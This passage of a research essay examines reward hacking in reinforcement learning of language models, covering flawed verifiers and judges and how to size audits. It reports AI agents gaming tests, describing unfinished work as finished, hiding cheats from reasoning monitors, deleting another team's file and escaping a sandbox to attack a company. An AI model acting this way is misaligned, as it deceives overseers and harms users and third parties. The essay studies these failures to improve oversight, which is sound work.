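The two words had such different effects because each came with a different way of answering. A model rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then solved the problem as usual, while one rewarded for "python" wrote a few lines of code that it could not run and made up a number as the result.

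Two measurements taken before training help to predict the outcome. The *initial trigger frequency* is the share of the untrained model's outputs that contain the trigger. The *conditional advantage* is how well those outputs do compared with other attempts at the same problem:

C(t) = average of A* over the outputs that contain trigger t

A* is the advantage training uses to compare each attempt with its group, but calculated with the true checker. If C is positive, attempts with the trigger are right more often than attempts without it.

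Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases, each of which appeared in 5–15% of OLMo's outputs at the start. They describe four of these runs in detail.

| Phrase the checker rewarded | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
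| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

"Let me verify" and "reason step by" have almost the same conditional advantage, but "reason step by" was twice as common. In the run that rewarded "let me verify", the model never adopted the phrase, and it learned normally. In the run that rewarded "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions over and over without answering. "To the result" was about as common as "reason step by" but usually came with correct work, so accuracy only levelled off. The researchers picked these single runs as illustrations, though the other phrases broadly fit the same pattern.

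Another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote "python" during training, and the flaw did it no harm.

Anyone reading the outputs would immediately notice a page of repeated instructions. More importantly, a wrong sum takes the same effort to check whether it comes with "Certainly" or "python", yet one flaw left Qwen3 at 64.3% accuracy and the other at 0.6%. The effort of checking can't explain this difference, but frequency and conditional advantage can. That effort hardly varied in these experiments, though, so they don't show how much a larger variation would matter.

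When the checker approved wrong "python" outputs only 80% of the time, training slowed down a lot but no longer collapsed. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the word and learned almost normally. The trigger was equally common at the start of all these runs, so the miss rate made the difference. If flaws that take longer to check are missed more often, as (a) says, checking time could determine whether training reinforces an exploit the model can reach. Egashira and colleagues set the miss rate directly, so they tested only how it affects training, not whether it rises with checking time.

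### Error rates are a poor guide

The checker that approved half of all wrong answers did far less damage than the one that approved only those containing "python", although the second made fewer mistakes at the start. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi also find that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. In one study they cite, a model trained with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped at random still scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. In another, a judge tended to approve responses that opened like a chain of reasoning, and 94% of the trained system's outputs came to consist only of the words "Thought Process:".

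In one experiment, a judge had eight planted biases. Systems began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never found the other two.

The survey also reports exceptions. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of rewards were random, so the structure of the errors doesn't fully determine how training turns out. The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a system, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical.

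### How approved errors displace correct work

The collapse with "python" does not fit easily with the earlier arithmetic of selection, in which flawed work gained on sound work only if the evaluator approved it more often or if it took less effort to produce. In this experiment the checker approved every correct answer, so wrong answers with the trigger should at best have kept pace with correct ones.

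That arithmetic treats each kind of output as separate. In a neural network, an adjustment that makes one output more likely also changes the probability of others. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out the consequences for a checker that never rejects correct work. The ratio of approved errors to correct answers grows when

(h − g)·(g − n) + q·|h − g|² > 0

Here h, g and n are the directions in which the model's parameters must move to make approved errors, correct answers and rejected answers more likely, respectively, and q is the share of approved answers that are wrong. The first term is positive if learning to give correct answers instead of rejected ones also favours approved errors over correct answers. The second term is never negative, and for given directions it grows with q. So errors that are already common tend to become more common, even at equal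 approval rates.

In a simple simulation, Moya and colleagues kept the checker the same and varied the share of approved answers that were wrong at the start of training. When that share was 10%, correctness improved with training. At 30%, correctness improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout.

They found the same kind of decline in a small language model that had to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt also included a hint in which the last two digits were right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint earned full reward. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that the checker would reject. At the end, the checker approved 99.4% of answers to test questions, but only 2.2% were correct. About half of the approved answers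 would have been correct if correct answers and copied hints had increased at the same rate. Copying follows the same simple procedure for every question, which probably made it easier to learn than applying the rules.

The checker reads two digits and skips the rest, as a hurried rater might. Its flaw came from how the researchers built it, because a program could have read the other digits in almost no time.

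### Padding that a proxy can't see

A proxy that measures the wrong thing can miss a flaw no matter how much checking it does. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) had models explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked an action. Each case has ten features, such as the tool in use and the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible cases, so a program can work out exactly which features decided each one.

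The true reward combines precision, the share of cited features that mattered, with recall, how fully the explanation covers a set of features sufficient for the decision. One of the flawed proxies measured only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. If three features are enough, an explanation that cites those three plus five irrelevant ones gets the maximum score from this proxy, but its precision of 3/8 lowers its true reward to about 0.55.

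The model learned to exploit this gap during training. After 150 steps, the proxy averaged 0.940 on policies the model hadn't seen, while the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The average number of features cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5, and from 5.1 to 8.6 in a second run. Training on the true reward instead raised it to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another, and those models cited about four features. A proxy that measured only recall also led to padding.

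It's hard to say how much effort this padding takes to check. A reader would probably find eight features out of ten suspicious at a glance, but showing which ones are irrelevant means working through the policy. Either way, a precision term calculated from information the researchers already had would have penalised the padding, so a lack of time didn't cause the proxy's error.

Arunkumar and colleagues also tried to predict each failure by auditing the proxies alone. They wrote explanations of known quality, some faithful and some padded or otherwise flawed, and recorded how often each proxy preferred the worse of two. They call this rate the selection error and count a tie as half an error. They also recorded whether each proxy scored explanations too high or too low on average, and used a short pilot run to see how often all attempts at a case got the same score.

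The type of failure matched these measurements. The proxy that rewarded sufficiency preferred the worse explanation 20.8% of the time and scored too high on average, and the models exploited it. A checker that tested only whether the explanation named the right decision had a selection error of 50.4%, no better than chance. It soon gave every attempt full marks, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. Proxies that gave inaccurate scores but still ranked explanations mostly correctly did little or no harm.

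The audit found that one proxy, which used a language model to read the explanations, had a low selection error (9.0%) and gave scores that were slightly too low on average. The researchers had expected the models to exploit this proxy because its scores started out higher than the true reward. Training with it ended at a true reward of 0.865, about as good as training on the true reward itself.

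The audit did not predict the size of the damage. Compared with training on the true reward, training on the proxy that rewarded sufficiency lowered true reward by about 0.22 in the original runs, but by only 0.02 to 0.10 in ten replication runs. The researchers tested several explanations, such as numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, and none accounted for the gap. The model's starting ability did matter. When one model received more preparatory training, the damage rose from 0.017, which could have been chance, to 0.087. Perhaps the weaker version was not yet good enough to exploit the proxy, which would fit the reachability view.

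The researchers compared damage with an audit they carried out after the original runs, so only the replications test whether the audit predicts damage. The audit also covers only flaws that someone thought to include among the test explanations. Padding is easy to think of, but a subtler exploit might be missing from the audit for the same reason that an evaluator would miss it.

### Weak judges, strong judges and confused judges

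Outside mathematics and code, developers often use a language model to mark answers against a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models this way on medical and science questions. Every 25 steps, they used three stronger models to check whether the answers met the criteria that the marking model had just begun to credit. They counted a credit as wrong if all three stronger models rejected it.

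| Judge used in training | Wrong share of new credits, medicine | Wrong share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The researchers repeated the medical run with the weaker judge on models two and four times as large. Again, the share that was wrong began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

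The share could rise without any change in the judge's miss rate if the model ran out of real improvements to make. But the model trained with the weaker judge did get worse on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, where its score peaked at step 200 and later fell by a quarter of what it had gained.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted all 53,447 wrong credits by the type of mistake the judge made. In 33% of cases, the criterion asked for two things and the answer provided only one. In 21%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the specific claim. In 18%, the judge inferred something that the answer never stated, and in 17%, the answer made the main claim without the reason or qualification that the criterion required. In most of the rest, the judge confused one concept with a related one.

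A careful reader can often notice that half of a criterion is unmet by rereading the criterion, while telling apart two related medical concepts may take expertise. If training had steered the models towards errors that are harder to check, the mix should have shifted towards the second kind, but it barely changed during training. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, of the same kinds and in similar proportions. This is evidence against (b), at least for these judges.

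The evidence isn't conclusive, because the categories track checking effort only loosely and each setup had a single training run. The study also used the three stronger models to judge what was wrong, so a flaw too subtle for any of them to detect would have counted as a real improvement. The study could therefore have missed the errors that (b) is about.

The rubrics were also flawed. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 3.6% required the judge to check that the answer was correct. In the medical run with the stronger judge, answers went from meeting 26% of the safety-disclaimer criteria to meeting 60%, but only from 36% to 39% of the correctness criteria. Answers also nearly tripled in length. Judges who compared answers without seeing the rubric preferred the untrained model on 78% of questions and rated the trained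 model's answers as less accurate.

The difficulty of checking answers may have shaped these rubrics, since listing facts to mention takes less work than anticipating every way an answer could mislead. But the low weight on correctness is probably enough to explain why training neglected it.

Two other cases fit (b) better. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which systems learned to exploit judges that gave verdicts without reasoning, whatever the judges' size. Judges that reasoned first were harder to fool, but systems trained on them produced outputs that also misled the more accurate judge used as the reference. One would expect this if better checking leaves only the errors that take more effort to detect. But these outputs did especially well in creative writing, which has no answer key, so it's hard to say how much effort a correct verdict would take.

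The other case comes from *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out tasks on a simulated smartphone. Its evaluator uses exact comparison for details such as which email the agent replied to, and a language model to judge the wording of messages. An agent trained on this evaluator learned to fill its messages with strings that looked like increasingly complex code. The judge could not handle these strings and approved the messages. In the published example, the user wanted to know which contact shared the most calendar events with them. The agent replied with a long series of nested conditions that did not name a contact.

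This is the clearest example of training moving towards outputs that are harder for an evaluator to check, since the strings became more complex as training went on. But they were hard to check only for the judge, as a person would have seen within seconds that the message didn't answer the question. Froger and colleagues also didn't test whether simple nonsense would have worked as well, so complexity may not have been what caused the judge's error.

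The case also shows that initial trigger frequency, a count of what a system does before training, would miss an exploit that the system reaches in many small steps. The untrained agent presumably almost never wrote such elaborate strings, but it could have reached them gradually if slightly odd messages earned approval and made odder ones more likely.

### Which flaws last

Reachability explains well which flaws these systems found. The effort checking takes may matter more for how long a flaw lasts, because developers can only repair flaws they notice.

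A monitor that sees only the training records, however detailed, can't tell whether the checker is approving wrong answers. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing a case in which every answer the checker approves is correct with one in which some of those same answers are wrong. The checker gives the same rewards in both cases, so the system learns the same things and the records are identical. Finding the errors requires checking the outputs by other means.

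Such a check can help a great deal when it is reliable. In the digit-replacement task, the researchers audited a quarter of the approved answers and adjusted training to suppress the errors they found. Final accuracy on test questions was 95.2%, compared with 2.2% without this correction. But their audits never made a mistake, whereas real audits, as the tax audits showed, are least reliable on the errors that take the most effort to find.

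Suppose training discovers obvious and subtle exploits equally often, and developers inspect some outputs every week. Each week they have a 50% chance of noticing an obvious exploit and a 5% chance of noticing a subtle one. An obvious exploit then lasts two weeks on average and a subtle one 20 weeks, so about ten times as many subtle exploits would be active at any given time. Even if training found obvious exploits five times as often, the subtle ones would still outnumber them two to one.

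The experiments offer only hints that this happens. Froger and colleagues were able to end the strange messages with one extra check on style because the messages were so obviously wrong. The padded explanations could have lasted longer, because when Arunkumar and colleagues tried their models on real access policies, the one with the padding habit had the highest combined score. Citing nearly everything happened to work well there, and the model's low precision was the only sign of the problem. Nobody has planted flaws that differ in how hard they are to verify and recorded how long developers take to repair them.

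### An experiment that could separate the two

None of these experiments varies how much effort checking takes while holding reachability fixed, and Gupta and Joshi's survey doesn't describe one that does. The simulation by Moya and colleagues instead varied reachability, by changing how common approved errors were at the start, and kept the checker the same.

An experiment could have a model write short reports that need one figure from each of ten databases. Each look-up would slightly reduce the model's reward, so the model would earn more by inventing a figure if the judge didn't notice. The researchers would first train the model to invent figures from every database equally often, say 5% of the time. They would then pick five databases at random and give the judge a tool that finds those figures immediately. For the other five, the judge would have to work out the figure from raw tables,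 with a fixed limit on its effort. Other runs would use a different random five, and some would start with invention rates of 1% or 20%.

The same invented figure would then take little effort to check in one run and a lot in another, but be equally easy for the model to produce in both. Both views predict some shift towards the databases without the tool, since training doesn't reward errors that the judge always catches. The test of (c) is whether checking effort or the starting rate better predicts how often the model invents each figure after training.

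The researchers should also measure the judge's miss rate for each database. If the miss rates explain the whole effect of checking effort, then effort matters only because the judge misses more errors when checking is harder, as one would expect if the model learns from rewards alone. In some runs, the researchers could tell the model which databases the judge can search. If the model began to favour the databases the judge can't search before earning any reward for doing so, it would be responding directly to how hard they are to check, much as taxpayers do when they leave out cash income.

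Finally, reviewers who don't know about the setup could spend an hour a week reading the reports and correct the judge whenever they spot an invented figure. The number of weeks each kind of invention survived would show whether flaws that take more effort to check last longer.

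## What is seen in coding agents and frontier models

Outsiders can only watch what a finished commercial AI model does. They can't plant a flaw in the reward that trains it, so they rarely know which behaviour training reinforced, or why. Some of the failures they report are hard to notice, while others could be spotted by anyone in seconds.

### Unfinished work described as finished

In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research described his experience with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. He often left them to work alone for long periods on tasks near the limit of their abilities.

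Greenblatt once asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that users could interrupt it partway through an operation. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program went on using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they ran hadn't changed. In its summary, the model described keeping the old functions as a deliberate choice for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the restructuring, it answered that it hadn't.

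In another case, a model ran a script to set up new computers and reported that the task was done, although the script had printed errors. In a third, a model wrote questions that were supposed to require several steps of reasoning, but the questions contained the result of an intermediate step. The model showed Greenblatt a sample without comment, then identified the problem immediately when he asked if there were any issues.

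Each fault in the restructured program and the dataset took one question to expose. The faults were hard to find only for someone who didn't think to ask, or for an automatic grader that couldn't ask questions.

The models typically skipped the harder parts, where they were more likely to make a mistake and a program couldn't easily check the result. Greenblatt mainly blames how developers grade hard-to-check work. He guesses that training rewarded models for leaving out parts that might have failed visibly and for not mentioning the omission. This would be a clear case of (b), since an omission that takes more effort to notice would replace a visible failure. He suspects learned habits rather than deliberate sabotage.

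But Greenblatt also describes a cause unrelated to checking. Opus 4.5 could process 200,000 tokens at once and often stopped just before it reached that limit. Opus 4.6 had a limit of a million tokens and left far fewer tasks badly unfinished, which he attributes mostly to the higher limit. If training penalised long attempts or cut them off, models could have learned to stop early on any large task, including those that are easy to check.

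Cheating was most common on very hard tasks without a clean automatic score, especially when the cheat was close to something the model should have been doing anyway. For example, building an attack on a piece of software may require simulating some parts of the target while working on others, and the models sometimes presented mostly simulated results as a complete success. Greenblatt saw cheating in well over half of the runs on some kinds of task with these properties. Cheats close to normal work are easy to reach, so his observations fit the reachability view at least as well as (c).

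He also noticed that another model's ratings of the work could correlate surprisingly poorly with real progress. Runs that cheated achieved less but looked better. If reviewers approve such runs more often than honest ones, selecting runs by their verdicts makes cheating more common, as in the earlier arithmetic of selection.

The replies under the post offer more examples than objections. One reader describes agents in a project called AI Village that marked hacking exercises as completed without solving them and used a chess program in a tournament between agents. Neither sounds hard to check, so they fit poorly with Greenblatt's emphasis on hard-to-check work. Greenblatt raises the more serious doubts himself. He says it isn't always clear whether a model could have done the work properly, and he expects people who closely supervise a model on ordinary programming to see far fewer problems.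 Some people also told him that OpenAI's Codex oversells its work less.

Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. Both forecasts are for tasks about as hard to check as his own, and as demanding for the models available at the time. He thought similar problems very likely to persist where experts often disagree, programs can't verify the result, and judging the work may take nearly as much effort as doing it. Companies have commercial reasons to fix the problems customers notice, but he doubts that these will be enough to fix the rest. At the start of 2025 he had expected the main problem to be blatant cheating that people could often detect afterwards. He now expects it to be poor work that looks good, in areas that are hard to check.

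### Code that passes the tests but not the maintainers

Greenblatt's account is one person's impression. In a narrower but more careful study from March 2026, four maintainers of three open-source Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, of which 265 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers, who decide what enters a project's code, didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

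The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so the researchers divided the models' approval rates by 68% to allow for the reviewers' inconsistency. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes didn't fix the reported problem, and others fixed it but broke something else. A test could have caught either fault if someone had thought of the right case, so these rejections are further examples of the gaps that audits of test suites have found. The maintainers rejected other changes mainly for code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions, which tests of a program's behavior can't detect. An automatic style checker could have caught some of these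 problems, but the maintainers didn't have one for these reviews.

Code quality therefore doesn't fit neatly into (a). A maintainer can often see that code is wordy by reading it, but such code passes the tests, however long they run, because they measure something else. These outputs weren't long either. The original human fixes changed about 17 lines on average.

The study includes five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, so it gives some idea of how the faults shifted as models improved. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, the share of changes that maintainers would merge hardly rose, but many changes that would once have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality, as (b) predicts. The step from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet does not fit this pattern, because the main improvement was in code quality. From the oldest model to the second oldest,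 more changes passed both checks, but more also passed the tests without properly fixing the problem.

If (b) held steadily, the gap between the tests' scores and the maintainers' scores should widen over time. The maintainers' scores did rise 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the tests' scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend.

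The maintainers are also an imperfect deep audit. They rejected about a third of the human changes that projects had once accepted, perhaps because standards had changed or because reviewers differ. The models had one attempt each, whereas human contributors can revise their work after feedback. So the study shows that maintainers would reject a lot of work that passes the tests, but not that the models couldn't do better.

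### A penalty on written reasoning

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to this reasoning. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

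Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty applied to the model's reasoning. The run was not part of any model that Google released. During training, signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of cases in which the reasoning did not mention the cheat rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating at about the same rate throughout, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

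If the signs in the solutions are a fair count of cheats, the number of openly mentioned cheats fell by only about a tenth. On that count, for every 100 cheats at the start there were 126 at the end. The number that the model mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. The 61% fall in the words may be much larger because the model used fewer of them per cheat, or because it stopped discussing shortcuts that it considered and then rejected.

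The cheating shifted to where a monitor that reads only the reasoning is less likely to see it, because about four times as many cheats now went unmentioned. But there is no sign that the cheats became harder to find for a reviewer who examines the solutions, and Google's own count relied on features of those solutions.

Reachability also explains the result. The model already cheated without mentioning it in about one case in nine, so training had plenty of silent cheats to reinforce. We can't separate the two predictors using Google's run, because the silent cheats were both harder for the monitor to detect and common from the start.

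Reasoning can also become misleading when nobody penalises talk of cheating. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reproduces earlier training experiments with openly available models. Some runs included a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model's outputs. In those runs, the models learned to cheat while their reasoning described solving the problem properly. Perhaps honest-sounding reasoning was closer to what the original model would have written. Misleading reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to avoid a monitor.

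### Cheating that takes little effort to spot

Obvious cheating still isn't rare in many models. It should be rare by now if optimization mainly drove AI systems toward errors that take a lot of work to check.

The security startup Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

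| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Every model gets the same task, and the missing file takes the same effort to find. The effort of checking therefore can't explain why one model cheats in fewer than 1% of runs and another in more than 60%, though the developers' checks during training may have differed.

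Coding tasks with no honest solution are even simpler to score, because any solution that passes is a cheat. According to Greenblatt, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report published with the model) gives a cheating rate of about 20% on such tasks, even when the model is clearly told not to cheat. Earlier models had similar rates. He guesses that Anthropic was trying to reduce this behaviour. If he is right, it persisted even though the company could detect it with very little effort.

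A defender of (b) could answer that cheating is easy to detect only because the testers know the task is impossible. During training, a developer may not know which of thousands of tasks have no honest solution, and finding out could take a lot of work. A cheat that is obvious in the test might have been hard to detect when training reinforced it. This is plausible, but nobody has published the training data that would confirm it.

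The newer results partly fit Greenblatt's forecast of rapid improvement. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less often than Claude Opus 5, although the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But Gray Swan's scenarios aren't matched to the long, unattended projects Greenblatt had in mind. They also provide little evidence about his other forecast, for work that is very hard to check, because the benchmark can only count cheating that it recognises.

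The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Greenblatt, by contrast, could usually find out what a model had left undone by asking it directly. If models stop answering such questions accurately, the same omissions will take more effort to find.

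Agents are also more likely to cheat after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents, which used six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any teammate's work to copy. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. On a new problem with no earlier submissions to look at, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat did so themselves, compared with 32% of those that had seen none.

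The new problem was presumably just as easy to check for both groups, so the difference comes from having seen an example. This resembles reachability, since an example makes the behaviour more likely without changing the evaluator. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. But Vaid's agents weren't trained between rounds, so the experiments don't show which cheats training would have reinforced.

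Some models take the checks into account. OpenAI has published reasoning in which a model with an impossible coding task considered whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its answer and would catch what it was doing. This is the situation in which (c) is most likely to hold. Excerpts like this show that such reasoning happens, but not how often it determines which cheat a model uses.

### Failures that nobody records

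All these observations depend on someone noticing the failure. The number of recorded failures of a given kind is

recorded = actual number × chance that someone notices

Suppose a company's records contain 90 obvious cheats and 10 subtle ones. If its reviewers notice 90% of obvious cheats and 10% of subtle ones, there were 100 of each. If they notice 90% of both, there were 100 obvious cheats and about 11 subtle ones. The records are the same in both cases, so the company can't tell from them which kind is more common without separate estimates of how often reviewers notice each.

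The chance of detecting cheating can be very low. For *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 tasks from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and had each of the 1,518 runs audited individually. Cheating accounted for 37.1% of passes under the ordinary instructions. Models had searched the internet for published solutions or read the answers from the test's own files. One earlier audit had found cheating in 3.4% of successful runs, and another in 0.3% of all logs. The new audit covered different models, so cheating may have become more common, but a tenfold difference suggests that the earlier audits missed many cases.

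Stricter instructions in the same study reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the systems that ran the test. The study doesn't establish that probing takes longer to find in a log than a web search does, so the shift may not have made the cheating harder to see.

Finding a cheat in a long log can be difficult even for a reviewer that knows what to look for. 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, describes a test from Meta with 169 logs of AI agents doing research. The typical log has more than a million characters. Logs contain 264 commands on average, and typically just one is part of the cheat. The best model tested, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that combines how many of the cheating commands it found with how many of the commands it flagged were part of the cheat. A reviewer might recognise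 the command quickly once someone pointed it out, so most of the effort of checking lies in the search. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from 2025, warned that checking agents by hand was unlikely to keep up as their work grew more complex.

Public reports have an additional filter, because a user must notice the problem and then bother to write about it. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaviour by AI agents. A language model sorted them into overlapping categories, including 622 reports of destructive actions, 217 of reward hacking and 15 of hidden backdoors. Users will usually notice if their files disappear, but they may never find a backdoor in their program. We therefore can't tell from the 15 reports whether backdoors are very rare or users almost never find them.

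The most conspicuous failures can become public because they harm someone else. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. Hugging Face itself disclosed the attack. When an agent invents one figure in a long report, there is no such victim with a reason to investigate.

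A shortage of recorded subtle failures is equally consistent with there being few of them, so we can't conclude that most failures are hidden. Records can also exaggerate how much failures concentrate in hard-to-check work. Greenblatt mostly used AI agents on difficult tasks and looked closely at the results, so he would have found more problems in such tasks even if the failure rate were the same everywhere. Where experts disagree about the right answer, a reviewer may mistake an honest error for overselling, or count a defensible choice as a failure.

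One way around these problems is to plant cheats that a program can always recognise. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this in a benchmark of computing tasks, because both people and model judges can be unreliable at detecting cheating. The count of planted cheats is then dependable however skilled the reviewers are, but it doesn't measure how often agents find cheats that the designers didn't plant. To correct ordinary incident counts, researchers would also need to hide cheats of varying difficulty among real logs and measure how many the usual reviewers find. In Meta's test, 128 of the 169 cheats are artificial ones of this kind, and 41 arose naturally. If natural cheats are better hidden than the ones people think to insert, even the corrected counts will be too low.

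## Consequences for the design of oversight

Developers who want to act on the claim can check more where errors get through, make the work easier to check, or optimize less on tasks that nobody can check well.

### How many outputs to audit

Suppose a routine reviewer accepts 95% of outputs with a certain flaw but only 60% of sound ones, perhaps because the sound ones contain caveats that look like mistakes. If an accepted output earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0, flawed outputs earn 0.95 on average and sound ones 0.6, so training favours the flaw.

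The developer now sends a random share q of the accepted outputs to a deep audit, which detects 80% of the flaws and never objects to sound work. An output caught with a flaw loses its reward and gets a penalty of L instead. On average, flawed work then earns

0.95 × (1 − 0.8q(1 + L))

This falls to 0.6, and the flaw loses its advantage, when

q = (0.95 − 0.6) / (0.95 × 0.8 × (1 + L)) ≈ 0.46 / (1 + L)

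If a caught output only loses its reward (L = 0), the developer has to audit about 46% of accepted outputs. An added penalty of L = 1 lowers this to 23%, and L = 9 lowers it to 4.6%. The required rate also depends on how many flaws the audit detects.

| Share of flaws the audit detects | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 46% | 23% | 4.6% |
| 40% | 92% | 46% | 9.2% |
| 10% | impossible | impossible | 37% |
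| 0% | impossible | impossible | impossible |

If the audit can't detect the flaw at all, the penalty never applies, and flawed work still earns 0.95 even if the developer audits every output and makes L very large. The audit reports would also list no flaws, so they would look perfect. Tax auditors missed the largest share of income where records were lacking, so a detection rate measured on ordinary flaws is probably too high for subtle ones. An audit that flags sound work as often as flawed work is equally useless, because it lowers both averages by the same proportion.

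Common training methods can cancel the effect of a large penalty, so raising the penalty may not make up for auditing less. The calculation assumes that training follows the average reward. The method described at the start, which compares each attempt with its group, also divides by the group's standard deviation. If an audit catches one of eight attempts and the other seven earn 1, the caught attempt gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty L is 0 or 9. When the group also includes rejected attempts, a large penalty can reinforce them. With four accepted attempts, three rejected and one caught, the rejected attempts get an advantage of −1 if L is 0 but +0.20 if L is 9. Leaving out the division would restore the penalty's effect on average, but rare large penalties would make training noisier.

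Accepting more sound work can greatly reduce the auditing needed. If the routine reviewer accepted 80% of sound outputs instead of 60%, the required audit rate without a penalty would fall from 46% to 20%. Making the audit perfect instead would lower it only to 37%.

Cheating is hardest to deter on tasks the model can't do, because honest work gets no reward. Without a penalty, no audit rate is high enough, since even a small chance of fooling the auditor is better than nothing. With a penalty of L = 1, the developer would have to audit 63% of accepted outputs. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures for impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Giving a reward of 0.3 for honestly admitting failure would reduce the required audit rate from 63% to 43%. But the developer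 would have to confirm that the task was impossible, or models might learn to give up on hard ones.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 flawed outputs. A careful checker needs about a minute to find the flaw in 900 of them and about an hour in the other 100. The reviewer misses 2% of the flaws that take a minute to find and 80% of those that take an hour. In total, the reviewer misses 98 flaws, or 9.8%.

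Work with a slow flaw earns 0.8, more than the 0.6 for sound work. A developer who knew only the average for flawed work, about 0.1, would conclude that no audits were necessary. Without a penalty, the developer would have to audit 31% of the accepted outputs that might contain a slow flaw, or 63% if the audit detects only 40% of such flaws. The average miss rate would also rise to 41% if training changed the mix so that half of the flaws were slow, even if the reviewer didn't change.

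Developers should report error rates separately for flaws that take different amounts of work to find. Grouping flaws this way requires timing careful checkers on outputs with known flaws. Some of these flaws have to be planted, because a flaw that nobody finds has no measured time. Developers should also report the rate of wrong rejections for each group, because a low miss rate alone can be misleading.

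Nobody knows before an audit which accepted outputs contain flaws that take a long time to find, so the developer can only choose what to audit by visible features, such as the type of task or the number of claims that lack a source. If these flaws also occur in outputs that look simple, those outputs need some random audits too.

### Model critics

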